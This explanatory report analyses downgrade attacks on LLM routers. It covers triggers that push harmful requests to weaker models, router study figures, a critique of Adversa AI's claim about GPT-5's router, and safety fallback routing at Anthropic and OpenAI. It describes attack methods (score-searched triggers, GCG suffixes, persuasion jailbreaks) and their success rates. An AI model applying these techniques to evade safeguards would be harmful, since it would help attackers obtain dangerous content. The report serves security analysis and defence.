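Of the four requests, the strong model complies only with C (25%) and the weak model complies with A, B and C (75%), so the formula predicts a 50% success rate when the router sends half to each model. But the actual rate at an even split depends on which requests go to which model. If the router sends A and B to the weak model and C and D to the strong one, the attacker succeeds with A, B and C, which is 75%. If it sends C and D to the weak model and A and B to the strong one, the attacker succeeds only with C, which is 25%.

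The exact expression adds a correction:

success = c_s + p(c_w − c_s) + Cov(r, d)

For each request, r is 1 if it goes to the weak model and 0 otherwise. The difference d is the weak model's compliance with that request minus the strong model's. The covariance of r and d is positive when d tends to be higher for the requests that the router sends to the weak model.

The measurements fit this explanation. The BERT classifier and similarity-weighted ranking let through more harmful answers than the formula predicts, and the Llama router let through fewer. All three had the same kind of gap before the attacker added any trigger, so the triggers can't be the main cause. The gaps are also small. For the BERT classifier without a trigger, the gap is two percentage points, or five prompts out of 250, and some of that may be chance if the models answer differently from run to run. When 96.2% of the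 prompts go to Mixtral, the router is hardly sorting them any more, so any correction to the formula must be small.

### Why requests are harder to move down than up

The researchers also tested both directions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The figures are the share of requests that switched models in the direction the attacker wanted.

| Router | Score search, up | Score search, down | Written, up | Written, down |
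|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 99% | 74% | 90% | 39% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% | 95% | 63% | 77% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 90% | 71% | 79% | 18% |
| Llama difficulty rating | 86% | 10% | 41% | 30% |

Moving requests up to the stronger model was easier than moving them down in every case except written triggers against matrix factorisation. Across all three ordinary benchmarks, most downward attacks moved less than 60% of the requests. The attacks that worked did considerable damage. Under matrix factorisation, the score search cut accuracy on the maths problems from 38% to about 15%, close to the 14% that Mixtral scored alone.

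This is probably because adding text to a request tends to make it look harder, especially when the text is the gibberish that a score search produces, with its rare words and odd combinations. A downward trigger therefore has to overcome an effect that helps an upward one. The researchers found that in the Llama router's internal representations, requests with triggers formed a tight cluster, well away from simple requests and closer to difficult ones.

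Some downward triggers backfired for this reason. The score search against the Llama router moved 8.7% of GPT-4o's harmful prompts down to Mixtral, which alone would have raised Mixtral's share from 50% to 54.4%. Instead the share fell to 47.8%, so the triggers must also have moved between 6% and 7% of all the prompts up to GPT-4o. The rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 40.4% to 39.5%. The effect was stronger on ordinary questions, where the same kind of attack reduced the weak model's share from 50% to 32.5% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and to 42.9% on MT-Bench.

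Written triggers worked much better against this router, moving 35.8% of the harmful prompts to the weaker model, presumably because readable text adds less to a prompt's apparent difficulty. An attacker with no access to the router's scores was therefore more successful than one who could use the scores to search for triggers or use the router's parameters. The score search tests triggers without a request attached, so a trigger that scores low alone can still raise the score of the combined text.

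### Routers that already prefer the weak model

The researchers set the threshold at the median of the harmful prompts, so GPT-4o received half of them. Real operators set thresholds using ordinary traffic, so harmful requests may divide very differently between the models.

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) examined this without any rerouting attack. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to the matrix factorisation router with its default threshold, using GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the weak one. They tried the plain requests, versions with a GCG suffix, and versions reworded by a jailbreak that uses techniques people use to persuade one another. A language model judged the answers. The last column below is calculated by applying the formula to their figures.

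| Form of request | Sent to Mistral-7B | GPT-4o complies | Mistral-7B complies | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| With GCG suffix | 84% | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Persuasion-based | 94% | 60% | 100% | 97.6% |

GPT-4o alone would have refused all 50 harmful requests sent without a trigger. The application, which routed requests between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, would have answered almost all of them, even with no attack on the router. The router sent only one or two of the 50 to GPT-4o (the study gives 2% in one place and 4% in another), so a trigger could have diverted at most two more to Mistral-7B.

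Other routers behaved differently. The BERT classifier sent 8% of the plain requests to the strong model, while the fine-tuned language model sent 48%. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. The router for Meta's models sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger Llama model. The router for Anthropic's models sent only 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku. Routing them to Haiku may not be dangerous, since it may well refuse them, but the study gives no compliance rates for these models.

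*RerouteGuard* reports scores consistent with these results. The median harmful prompt scored lower than the median MT-Bench question with both matrix factorisation (0.10 against 0.16) and the BERT classifier (0.42 against 0.51). Setting either router's threshold at its MT-Bench median would therefore send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. The Llama router scored harmful prompts higher than MT-Bench questions (0.16 against 0.11), which agrees with the more even split that Kassem and colleagues found.

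This makes the attack on matrix factorisation look less impressive. If that router sends 96% of harmful prompts to the weak model without a trigger, as it did with the plain requests, the formula gives a success rate of 73.4% with Mixtral and GPT-4o. The best triggers achieved the same rate starting from an even split between the two models. The comparison is rough, because four fifths of the prompts in *RerouteGuard* were jailbreaks, and Kassem and colleagues found that jailbreaks reached the strong model somewhat more often than plain requests did. Still, the even split probably makes the triggers look more necessary than they would be in practice.

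These routers seem to route requests more by subject than by difficulty. The matrix factorisation router sent all 1,000 simple arithmetic word problems in one set to GPT-4o, even though the weak model could have solved them. When Kassem and colleagues added words from maths or programming to requests about other subjects, 98% of the requests moved to the strong model. A harmful request that reads like someone asking for advice or for a piece of writing lacks those cues and goes to the weak model.

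The routers' training data may reinforce their tendency to send harmful requests to the weak model. Of 48 harmful requests that went to that model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. Kassem and colleagues call this a potential backdoor attack, but they offer no evidence that anyone planted the examples, as that term suggests. The routers learned from users' votes, which may offer a simpler explanation. Someone who asks a harmful question is likely to vote for a model that answers over one that refuses, and a router trained on such votes would learn that the strong model adds little. Kassem and colleagues don't test this explanation.

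### Jailbreaks and triggers get in each other's way

An attacker could combine a trigger, meant to send the request to the weak model, with a jailbreak in case the strong model receives it anyway. However, the router scores the whole text, so the jailbreak may also affect which model receives the request.

*RerouteGuard* compared how easily triggers moved each kind of harmful prompt. Direct questions and the short, readable prompts of PAIR were the easiest to move. AutoDAN and GCG prompts were harder, and DeepInception prompts were the hardest. Against the BERT classifier and similarity-weighted ranking, almost no trigger moved a DeepInception prompt.

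The researchers suggest that long templates and unreadable suffixes weaken the trigger. A short trigger makes up much of a one-sentence question but little of a story several paragraphs long, so it has less influence on the story's score. An unreadable suffix can also make the request look difficult and so accidentally act as an upward trigger.

The GCG results of Kassem and colleagues fit that explanation. The suffix raised the share of harmful requests routed to GPT-4o from 2% to 16%, and GPT-4o refused all of them, so the expected success fell from 98% to 84%. The persuasion-based version did better because GPT-4o complied with 60% of the requests it received, but total success was still only about the same as with plain requests.

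Jailbreaks can also make the underlying models more cautious. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of safety tests from an industry consortium, three large open models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the original prompts, although jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. Models may recognise the wording of a known jailbreak more easily than the harmful request inside it.

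The interference therefore hinders the attacker less than it first appears to. Short, direct requests are the easiest to reroute to the weak model, and rerouting also makes the most difference for them, because a well-trained strong model refuses nearly all of them. If a trigger works and the weak model answers such requests, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

### Rerouting gains less once a jailbreak works

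The compliance rates of Kassem and colleagues also show what happens when the attacker already has a jailbreak for the strong model. Assume that the router begins with an even split, that GPT-4o complies with none of the plain requests and 60% of the persuasion-based ones, and that Mistral-7B complies with everything. Expected success then depends on how many requests reach Mistral-7B:

| Sent to Mistral-7B | Plain request | Persuasion-based request |
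|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A trigger that sends every request to the weak model raises the success rate from 50% to 100% for plain requests, but only from 80% to 100% for persuasion-based ones. The gain is smaller because persuasion narrows the gap between the models' compliance rates from 100 percentage points to 40. If a jailbreak already worked every time on the strong model, rerouting would not raise the success rate.

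The persuasion-based jailbreak adds less when more requests already go to the weak model. It adds 30 points with an even split, but only 15 when three quarters of requests go to the weak model. At 98% it adds about one point, assuming that the rewording doesn't change the routing. Rerouting and the jailbreak are therefore largely substitutes, and an attacker will prefer whichever is easier to carry out on a given system.

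In this example, a trigger has to raise the share of requests sent to the weak model above 80% before it beats the jailbreak alone. In *RerouteGuard*, only the two attacks on the matrix factorisation router did that, and the written triggers barely passed, at 81.3%. Against the other three routers, an attacker would have done better with the jailbreak, provided that it worked as well on the strong model as persuasion did on GPT-4o. However, a single trigger can be reused for many requests, while a persuasion-based jailbreak has to reword each one.

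Compliance rates also depend on how strictly the answers are judged. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) notes that stricter judges cut the reported success of one attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 93% to 69%. Mistral-7B's perfect score may be partly due to a lenient judge. If a stricter judge lowered that score to 80%, rerouting could add at most 10 points to the persuasion-based request, instead of 20.

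### Newer models

All of these pairings are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and both Mistral models from 2023, and a version of Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) appeared as a preprint in March 2025. None of the newer studies below repeats the downward attack on a current pair of models, but they help to judge whether a cheaper model is still likely to be less strict.

Small models usually comply with harmful requests more often than large ones, according to research summarised in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* In one family, a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times easier to attack with direct requests than one with 12 billion. But a comparison of 63 small models found large differences between families, and among models distilled from DeepSeek, the success rate of GCG attacks rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. An attacker who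 assumes the cheapest model is the least strict will sometimes be wrong.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, ranked 12 open models by the usefulness of their answers and by security. Foundation-Sec-8B came ninth for usefulness and first for security, while Qwen3.5-27B came fourth for usefulness and ninth for security. If an application routed requests between only these two, an attacker would probably benefit more from a trigger that sent requests to Qwen3.5-27B, the more useful but less secure model, than from one that sent them to Foundation-Sec-8B. However, the security ranking covers more than refusals, including matters such as privacy, fairness and resistance to prompt injection.

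The same study tested existing routers on security prompts from sources they had not been trained on. It scored each router on a scale where choosing models at random scores 0 and choosing perfectly for every prompt scores 100. R2-Router, the best of the existing routers on familiar prompts, scored 0.3, and several others scored below zero. These routers don't appear to have the strong preference for the weak model that Kassem and colleagues found, but they were no better than chance at finding a safe model for unfamiliar attacks.

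The gap between models remains large in some pools. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, analysed published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. The safest model produced harmful output for 3.3% of them, while a model picked at random did so for 33.6%. Moving every request from the safest model to an average one would therefore raise the attacker's success rate by about 30 percentage points. They also consider an attacker who can force requests onto a cheap model. That attacker's success rate is the cheap model's harm rate, which is the formula with p equal to 1. They assume the attacker can force this routing and don't try to do it themselves.

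The strong model's compliance rate can change too. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker obtained 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five judges. It obtained 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1, with half as many families of attack. These are counts rather than rates, so they can't be used in the formula, but they suggest that an update can make a strong model less strict. An operator who measured both models last year may no longer know which one complies more often.

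A current application could therefore be far more or far less exposed than the one in *RerouteGuard*. Suppose its strong model complies with 5% of harmful requests and its weak model with 11%. The triggers that added about 30 percentage points with GPT-4o and Mixtral would add less than three, even if they moved just as many requests to the weak model.

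## GPT-5's router and the reported downgrade flaw

Researchers have measured downgrade attacks on open routers, but the best-known claim of such an attack involves ChatGPT. In August 2025, twelve days after OpenAI launched GPT-5, the security firm Adversa AI reported that adding a few words to a harmful request could send it to a weaker model, which would then answer it. The idea is plausible, and OpenAI's safety tests support part of it, but Adversa published nothing that identifies which model answered.

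### How the router worked

At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls them gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent.

That last signal let users influence the router by asking. OpenAI told paying users in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), that they could ensure the use of reasoning by telling ChatGPT to think hard. The router was therefore designed so that wording could move a request up, but OpenAI documented no wording that moved one down.

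OpenAI also kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand and which answers they preferred, so the same request might have gone to a different model a week later.

Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. Anyone could set off this fallback by sending enough messages. According to OpenAI's documents, these were the ways to reach each GPT-5 model:

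| Model | How a request reached it |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Router's choice for most questions |
| gpt-5-thinking | Router's choice for harder questions, or selected by a paying user |
| gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini | Fallback after a usage limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | Selected by users on some plans |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Called by developers through OpenAI's programming interface |

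### The backlash and the retreat from routing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the router as a fix for a confusing list of models, but many users wanted to choose from that list again. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several other models without notice. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, noted that the old models disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o. Others suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

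OpenAI gave way within days, and by 12 August it had put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that a setting also restored several other old models. According to Goldman, OpenAI also said it had fixed buggy routing and raised usage limits.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A short summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but daily use of ChatGPT had suffered because people preferred quick answers. If the figure is right,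 the fast model still handled most of free users' requests with the router on.

Paying users kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a settings page, according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers too, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. That entry doesn't mention business customers, who may still have the feature.

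By the end of October 2026, a user's plan largely determined the model in ordinary chats. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, while Go and free users got GPT-6 Luna, with a separate control for the amount of reasoning. ChatGPT could still switch models automatically for safety. Fallback at usage limits had also outlasted the original router and was still in place in July, when OpenAI introduced a new mini model for users who reached certain limits. OpenAI left that model out of the menu because it served only as a fallback.

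### Adversa's claim

Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE*, published on 19 August 2025, describes a trigger that users place in front of a jailbreak. The trigger makes the request seem simple or refers to an older model. The router then supposedly picks a model with weaker safeguards, which complies with a jailbreak that the reasoning model would refuse.

Adversa compares this to server-side request forgery, an attack in which someone gets a web server to fetch an address that outsiders cannot reach. In both cases, the system lets untrusted text determine where a request goes. The comparison describes the risk reasonably well, but it is not evidence that the attack worked on ChatGPT.

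Adversa's evidence is a series of screenshots. Adversa first found that one of its existing jailbreaks worked on GPT-5 without a trigger. ChatGPT then refused a more complex jailbreak, but when Adversa put a trigger in front of it, the jailbreak succeeded and the answer came almost immediately. When Adversa manually selected the reasoning model, ChatGPT took nearly a minute and refused. A second trigger, which repeated words associated with speed, also succeeded.

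Adversa concludes that the first trigger had moved the request from the reasoning model to a much smaller one.

### Which models could have answered

Adversa names GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano among the weaker models that might answer a request. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*, the most detailed press report, adds GPT-3.5. OpenAI's documents contradict both lists. They describe a router that chose between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, with the mini versions as fallbacks. They list GPT-4o as a model that GPT-5 replaced and GPT-5-nano as a model for developers, and their description of the system doesn't mention GPT-3.5.

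GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT during the twelve days between the launch and Adversa's post, as a model that paying users could select from the menu. Those users could try a jailbreak on GPT-4o without having to trick the router.

The mistake also undermines Adversa's estimate that routing saved OpenAI $1.86 billion a year, a figure that SecurityWeek repeated. Adversa assumed that nano handled between a fifth and a quarter of the traffic, though it warns that these are rough estimates.

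None of this rules out a downgrade, because the fast GPT-5 model was itself easier to jailbreak than the reasoning model. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had language models grade the answers. These are the shares of unsafe answers, calculated from the scores in the system card:

| Type of request | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
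| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, so an attacker had little to gain from reaching GPT-4o instead. On these tests, moving every request from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5-main would have raised the jailbreak success rate by about six percentage points at most. The gap could be much larger for a particular jailbreak, especially one that OpenAI didn't test.

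Adversa's explanation that the weaker model "lacks safety training" is wrong for the GPT-5 family. OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models to limit harmful detail in their answers. A smaller model was also not always less safe. On difficult prompts written by biologists trying to obtain dangerous information, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave acceptable answers 93.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the full gpt-5-thinking.

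### What the screenshots can't show

Adversa admits that it could not be sure GPT-4o answered when the request mentioned that model, and suggests that a smaller GPT-5 model may have answered instead. For the main test, it treats the speed of the answer as proof. A fast answer suggests that little reasoning took place, but it doesn't show that the trigger changed the model, because gpt-5-main was the usual choice anyway and may have produced the earlier refusal too. Adversa doesn't report how long that refusal took.

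The Decoder reported in August 2025 that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the regenerate button. This label may have been better evidence, but Adversa's post doesn't mention it. The label may not have shown every choice the router made, however. Tang and colleagues later tried to push ChatGPT towards its reasoning mode and reported that they couldn't see which model had answered.

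Selecting the reasoning model by hand was a useful control, but the trigger may also have weakened the answering model's refusal directly, since that model receives the trigger as part of its text. To rule this out, Adversa would have had to select the fast model by hand and try the jailbreak with and without the trigger.

Adversa also doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. It began to suspect routing because ChatGPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which Adversa considered too inconsistent for a single deterministic model. But chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so one model can refuse a request and later comply with it. Suppose a single model complies with a jailbreak 30% of the time and the trigger has no effect. The chance that it refuses without the trigger and then complies when the trigger is added is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Someone who tries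 three useless triggers has a 66% chance of seeing at least one appear to work.

Other explanations are also hard to exclude. OpenAI was repairing and retraining the router during those weeks. Adversa doesn't mention whether its account had reached a usage limit, in which case a mini model would have answered regardless of the prompt's wording. GPT-5 was also not hard to jailbreak by other means. Two other security teams, SPLX and NeuralTrust, had done so by the day after the launch, according to the United Nations University article *AI Social Engineering*. A successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the model had changed.

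### Press coverage without a second test

SecurityWeek interviewed Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief executive, and presented the flaw as the reason GPT-5 was easy to jailbreak. The article includes no comment from OpenAI or an outside researcher, and no test of its own. Red Hot Cyber's *Critical Downgrade Bug in Chat-GPT Leads to Jailbreak of Model* (2025) and TechNadu's *ChatGPT-5 Downgrade Attack Using Simple Text Commands Exposes Critical AI Security Bypass* also credit Adversa and treat its account as established. All three articles rest on the same screenshots, so they are not independent confirmations of the flaw.

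OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly, and no independent researcher appears to have published a reproduction. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way, because companies often don't comment on jailbreaks and it could have changed the router without announcing it.

### How plausible the attack is

The best argument for Adversa's claim is that OpenAI built the router to respond to what users asked for. If users could get the reasoning model by asking for careful thought, they could plausibly avoid it by asking for the opposite. The order of Adversa's results also fits this explanation. A long, complicated jailbreak may look like a hard problem, so the router might well have sent it to the reasoning model until the trigger made it look easier.

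Plain instructions were unreliable against the open routers that Shafran and colleagues tested, and pushing queries to a weaker model was usually harder than pushing them to a stronger one. This is only modest evidence against Adversa's claim, because those routers, unlike OpenAI's, didn't use a user's explicit intent as a signal.

Some wording could probably influence GPT-5's router in both directions, and this probably helped a jailbreak occasionally. It is much less likely that the router sent anyone to GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. It is unknown whether Adversa's trigger changed the model in the published examples.

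### What would settle it

The simplest evidence would be OpenAI's records of which model answered each of Adversa's messages. If gpt-5-thinking refused the jailbreak and gpt-5-main answered it once the trigger was added, Adversa was right about the routing. If gpt-5-main gave both responses, the trigger either affected that model directly or did nothing.

Without the records, an experimenter could compare automatic routing with a model selected by hand. The success rates below are invented to show what each explanation predicts:

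| Model selection | Trigger | If the trigger changes the routing | If it weakens the fast model's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | no | 5% | 5% |
| Automatic | yes | 40% | 40% |
| Fast model | no | 40% | 5% |
| Fast model | yes | 40% | 40% |
| Reasoning model | no | 5% | 5% |
| Reasoning model | yes | 5% | 5% |

The two explanations differ only in the third row, which Adversa didn't test. Testing it would require many different jailbreaks, several attempts at each in new conversations, and a judge who didn't know which answers came from requests with the trigger. Replacing the trigger with a harmless sentence of the same length would show whether any added text had the same effect. The experimenter should also record the model label for every answer and stay below the usage limits.

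Outsiders can no longer run this experiment on the original system. OpenAI scheduled the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 for removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). A test on a later router could show that this kind of attack works, but only OpenAI could determine what happened to Adversa's requests, and only if it kept the logs or a copy of the router from August 2025.

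## Moving flagged requests to another model as a safeguard

The routers described so far send requests to a weaker model to save money, which attackers can exploit if that model refuses less often. Anthropic also sends some requests to a weaker model, but for safety. Several of its 2026 models run with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. When a classifier flags a request on a dangerous subject, a less capable Claude model can answer instead.

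The best-known case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. At launch, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, was much better for users than a refusal.

### What the classifiers flag

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas:

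- offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw);
- much of dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons;
- distillation, which here means extracting a model's abilities or reasoning, typically to train a competitor;
- a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models.

The cybersecurity check has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe examines the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

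The replacement depends on the subject and on the model the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for the two Opus models:

| Chosen model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback |

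Anthropic outright blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning on Opus 5 and 5.5. The help page for Fable says such requests may fall back to another model, but Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, doesn't recommend a replacement model for them. The guide mentions Sonnet 5.5 falling back to Sonnet 5 but doesn't give the full routing for each model.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, whereas GitHub Copilot's router scores only the user's message. Anthropic's system can therefore react to a dangerous passage in a document, but whoever wrote the document can also influence which model answers.

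### What users and developers see

In Claude's apps, automatic switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the replacement model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again if the flagged text is still there. With automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

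Developers who call the models directly have to set up fallback themselves, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended replacement or by naming up to three models from a permitted list. In June 2026 the only permitted replacement for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, according to the documentation for an evaluation tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The response shows which model answered and where one model took over from another. Developers who don't set up fallback receive a refusal instead, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

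Only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an error, so an attacker can't reach the second model just by flooding the first. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands. For about an hour after a fallback, requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the second model, which avoids repeating a check that the conversation would probably fail again.

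Developers can still leave gaps. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so an application can have fallback in its main conversation but not in its subagents, the helper models that carry out parts of a task. A refusal is also returned as a successful response, so monitoring based on error rates won't detect it.

Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, to make large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards more expensive. The charge applies to requests involving biology, frontier-model development and reasoning extraction, where Anthropic measures few false positives. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity requests blocked before the model writes anything.

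### OpenAI's two kinds of safety routing

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The reasoning model should respond more carefully, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the replacement being less capable. As of October 2026, ChatGPT could still switch models for safety.

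OpenAI's handling of cyber risk is closer to Anthropic's. When it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests flagged for possible cyber misuse to the less capable GPT-5.2, and security professionals could apply for trusted access. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 models, so that pairing has probably changed.

### Why a less capable model can be safer

The earlier formula for expected success was based on how often each model complied with a harmful request. For a difficult task, success also depends on the model's ability. If c is the chance that a model complies and h is the chance that its help is good enough to complete the task, the attacker's success rate with that model is c × h.

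Suppose a strong model complies with 20% of harmful requests and completes 90% of the tasks it accepts. An attacker then succeeds 18% of the time. If a weak model never refuses but completes only 10% of the tasks, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. Sending the request to the weak model is safer, even though that model complies five times as often.

The gap in ability can be large, but it depends on the task. In one test, Anthropic gave models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to develop working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Moving a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the danger when the task is developing an exploit, but very little when it is reproducing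 a known vulnerability.

The same reasoning applies to biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can because it has less knowledge of the work. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards, so it may still refuse the request.

But Opus 4.8's cyber safeguards are much easier to get past. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get each model to complete short offensive tasks, restarting or rewinding when blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8. Many of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had chosen ones that older models could usually do. Someone who wants help with a task this easy is better off with Opus 4.8, but they can already select it from the menu, so the fallback doesn't give them any new access.

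Cost routing is riskier because operators use it for all kinds of requests, including harmful ones that a small model can answer well. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B were probably both capable of answering most of the harmful questions in the earlier experiments, and when models are equally capable, the only difference that matters is whether they refuse.

A less capable model does not always refuse fewer harmful requests. In tests without a system prompt, Anthropic judged 97.46% of Opus 4.8's responses to a broad set of harmful requests harmless, compared with 96.94% of Fable 5's. In a test of malicious coding requests, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%, and Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards refused 90.25%. Fable 5's advantage against cyber misuse comes largely from its classifiers.

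### What a classifier's mistakes cost

A false positive is a legitimate request that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful request that it misses. In an invented example, an application receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which ask for help with a cyberattack. Neither model refuses these requests, but the strong model would complete 90% of the attacks and the fallback model 10%.

| | No classifier | Narrow classifier | Broad classifier |
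|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | – | 4% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | – | 5% | 1% |
| Legitimate requests moved | 0 | 396 | 990 |
| Harmful requests left with the strong model | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks completed, with fallback | 90 | 14 | 10.8 |
| Attacks completed, with refusal instead | 90 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The narrow classifier correctly labels 96% of legitimate requests and 95% of harmful ones. But because harmful requests are rare, 396 of the 491 requests it flags, or four in five, are legitimate.

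Refusing flagged requests would stop more attacks than passing them to another model. But in this example the fallback model is already public, and it would complete 10 of the 100 attacks if the attackers used it directly. The strong model therefore adds four successful attacks with the narrow classifier and 0.8 with the broad one. The broad classifier prevents 3.2 more attacks than the narrow one, but it also gives weaker answers to another 594 legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an attack would be.

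According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". A narrow jailbreak may then get only requests inside this buffer past the classifiers, and not the dangerous ones.

### Does the replacement resist prompt injection as well?

The classifiers are meant to keep dangerous knowledge from the person asking. Indirect prompt injection is a different problem because the user is innocent. A replacement model chosen because it knows less about hacking won't necessarily be harder to mislead.

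Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 against attackers who kept refining their injections. Fable 5 should have the same underlying resistance as Mythos 5 because they are the same model. These are the results with reasoning switched on. Every row except the first gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, at least one success in 100 attempts | 4.8% | 9.6% |
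| Coding, model alone | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Computer use, model alone | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Browser, model alone | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Browser, with safeguards deployed in June | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser, with updated safeguards | 0% | 0.08% |

Opus 4.8 was clearly weaker against attacks in coding and computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. In the browser, it was slightly weaker without safeguards but much stronger with the safeguards deployed at the time. Updated safeguards that Anthropic planned to roll out almost removed the difference. The attackers could practise on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting everyday risk.

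Opus 5, the replacement for biology requests, appears to be a better replacement when it comes to resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on it in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists attacks better than Sonnet 4.6, but that doesn't show how it compares with Sonnet 5.5, the model it replaces after a flag.

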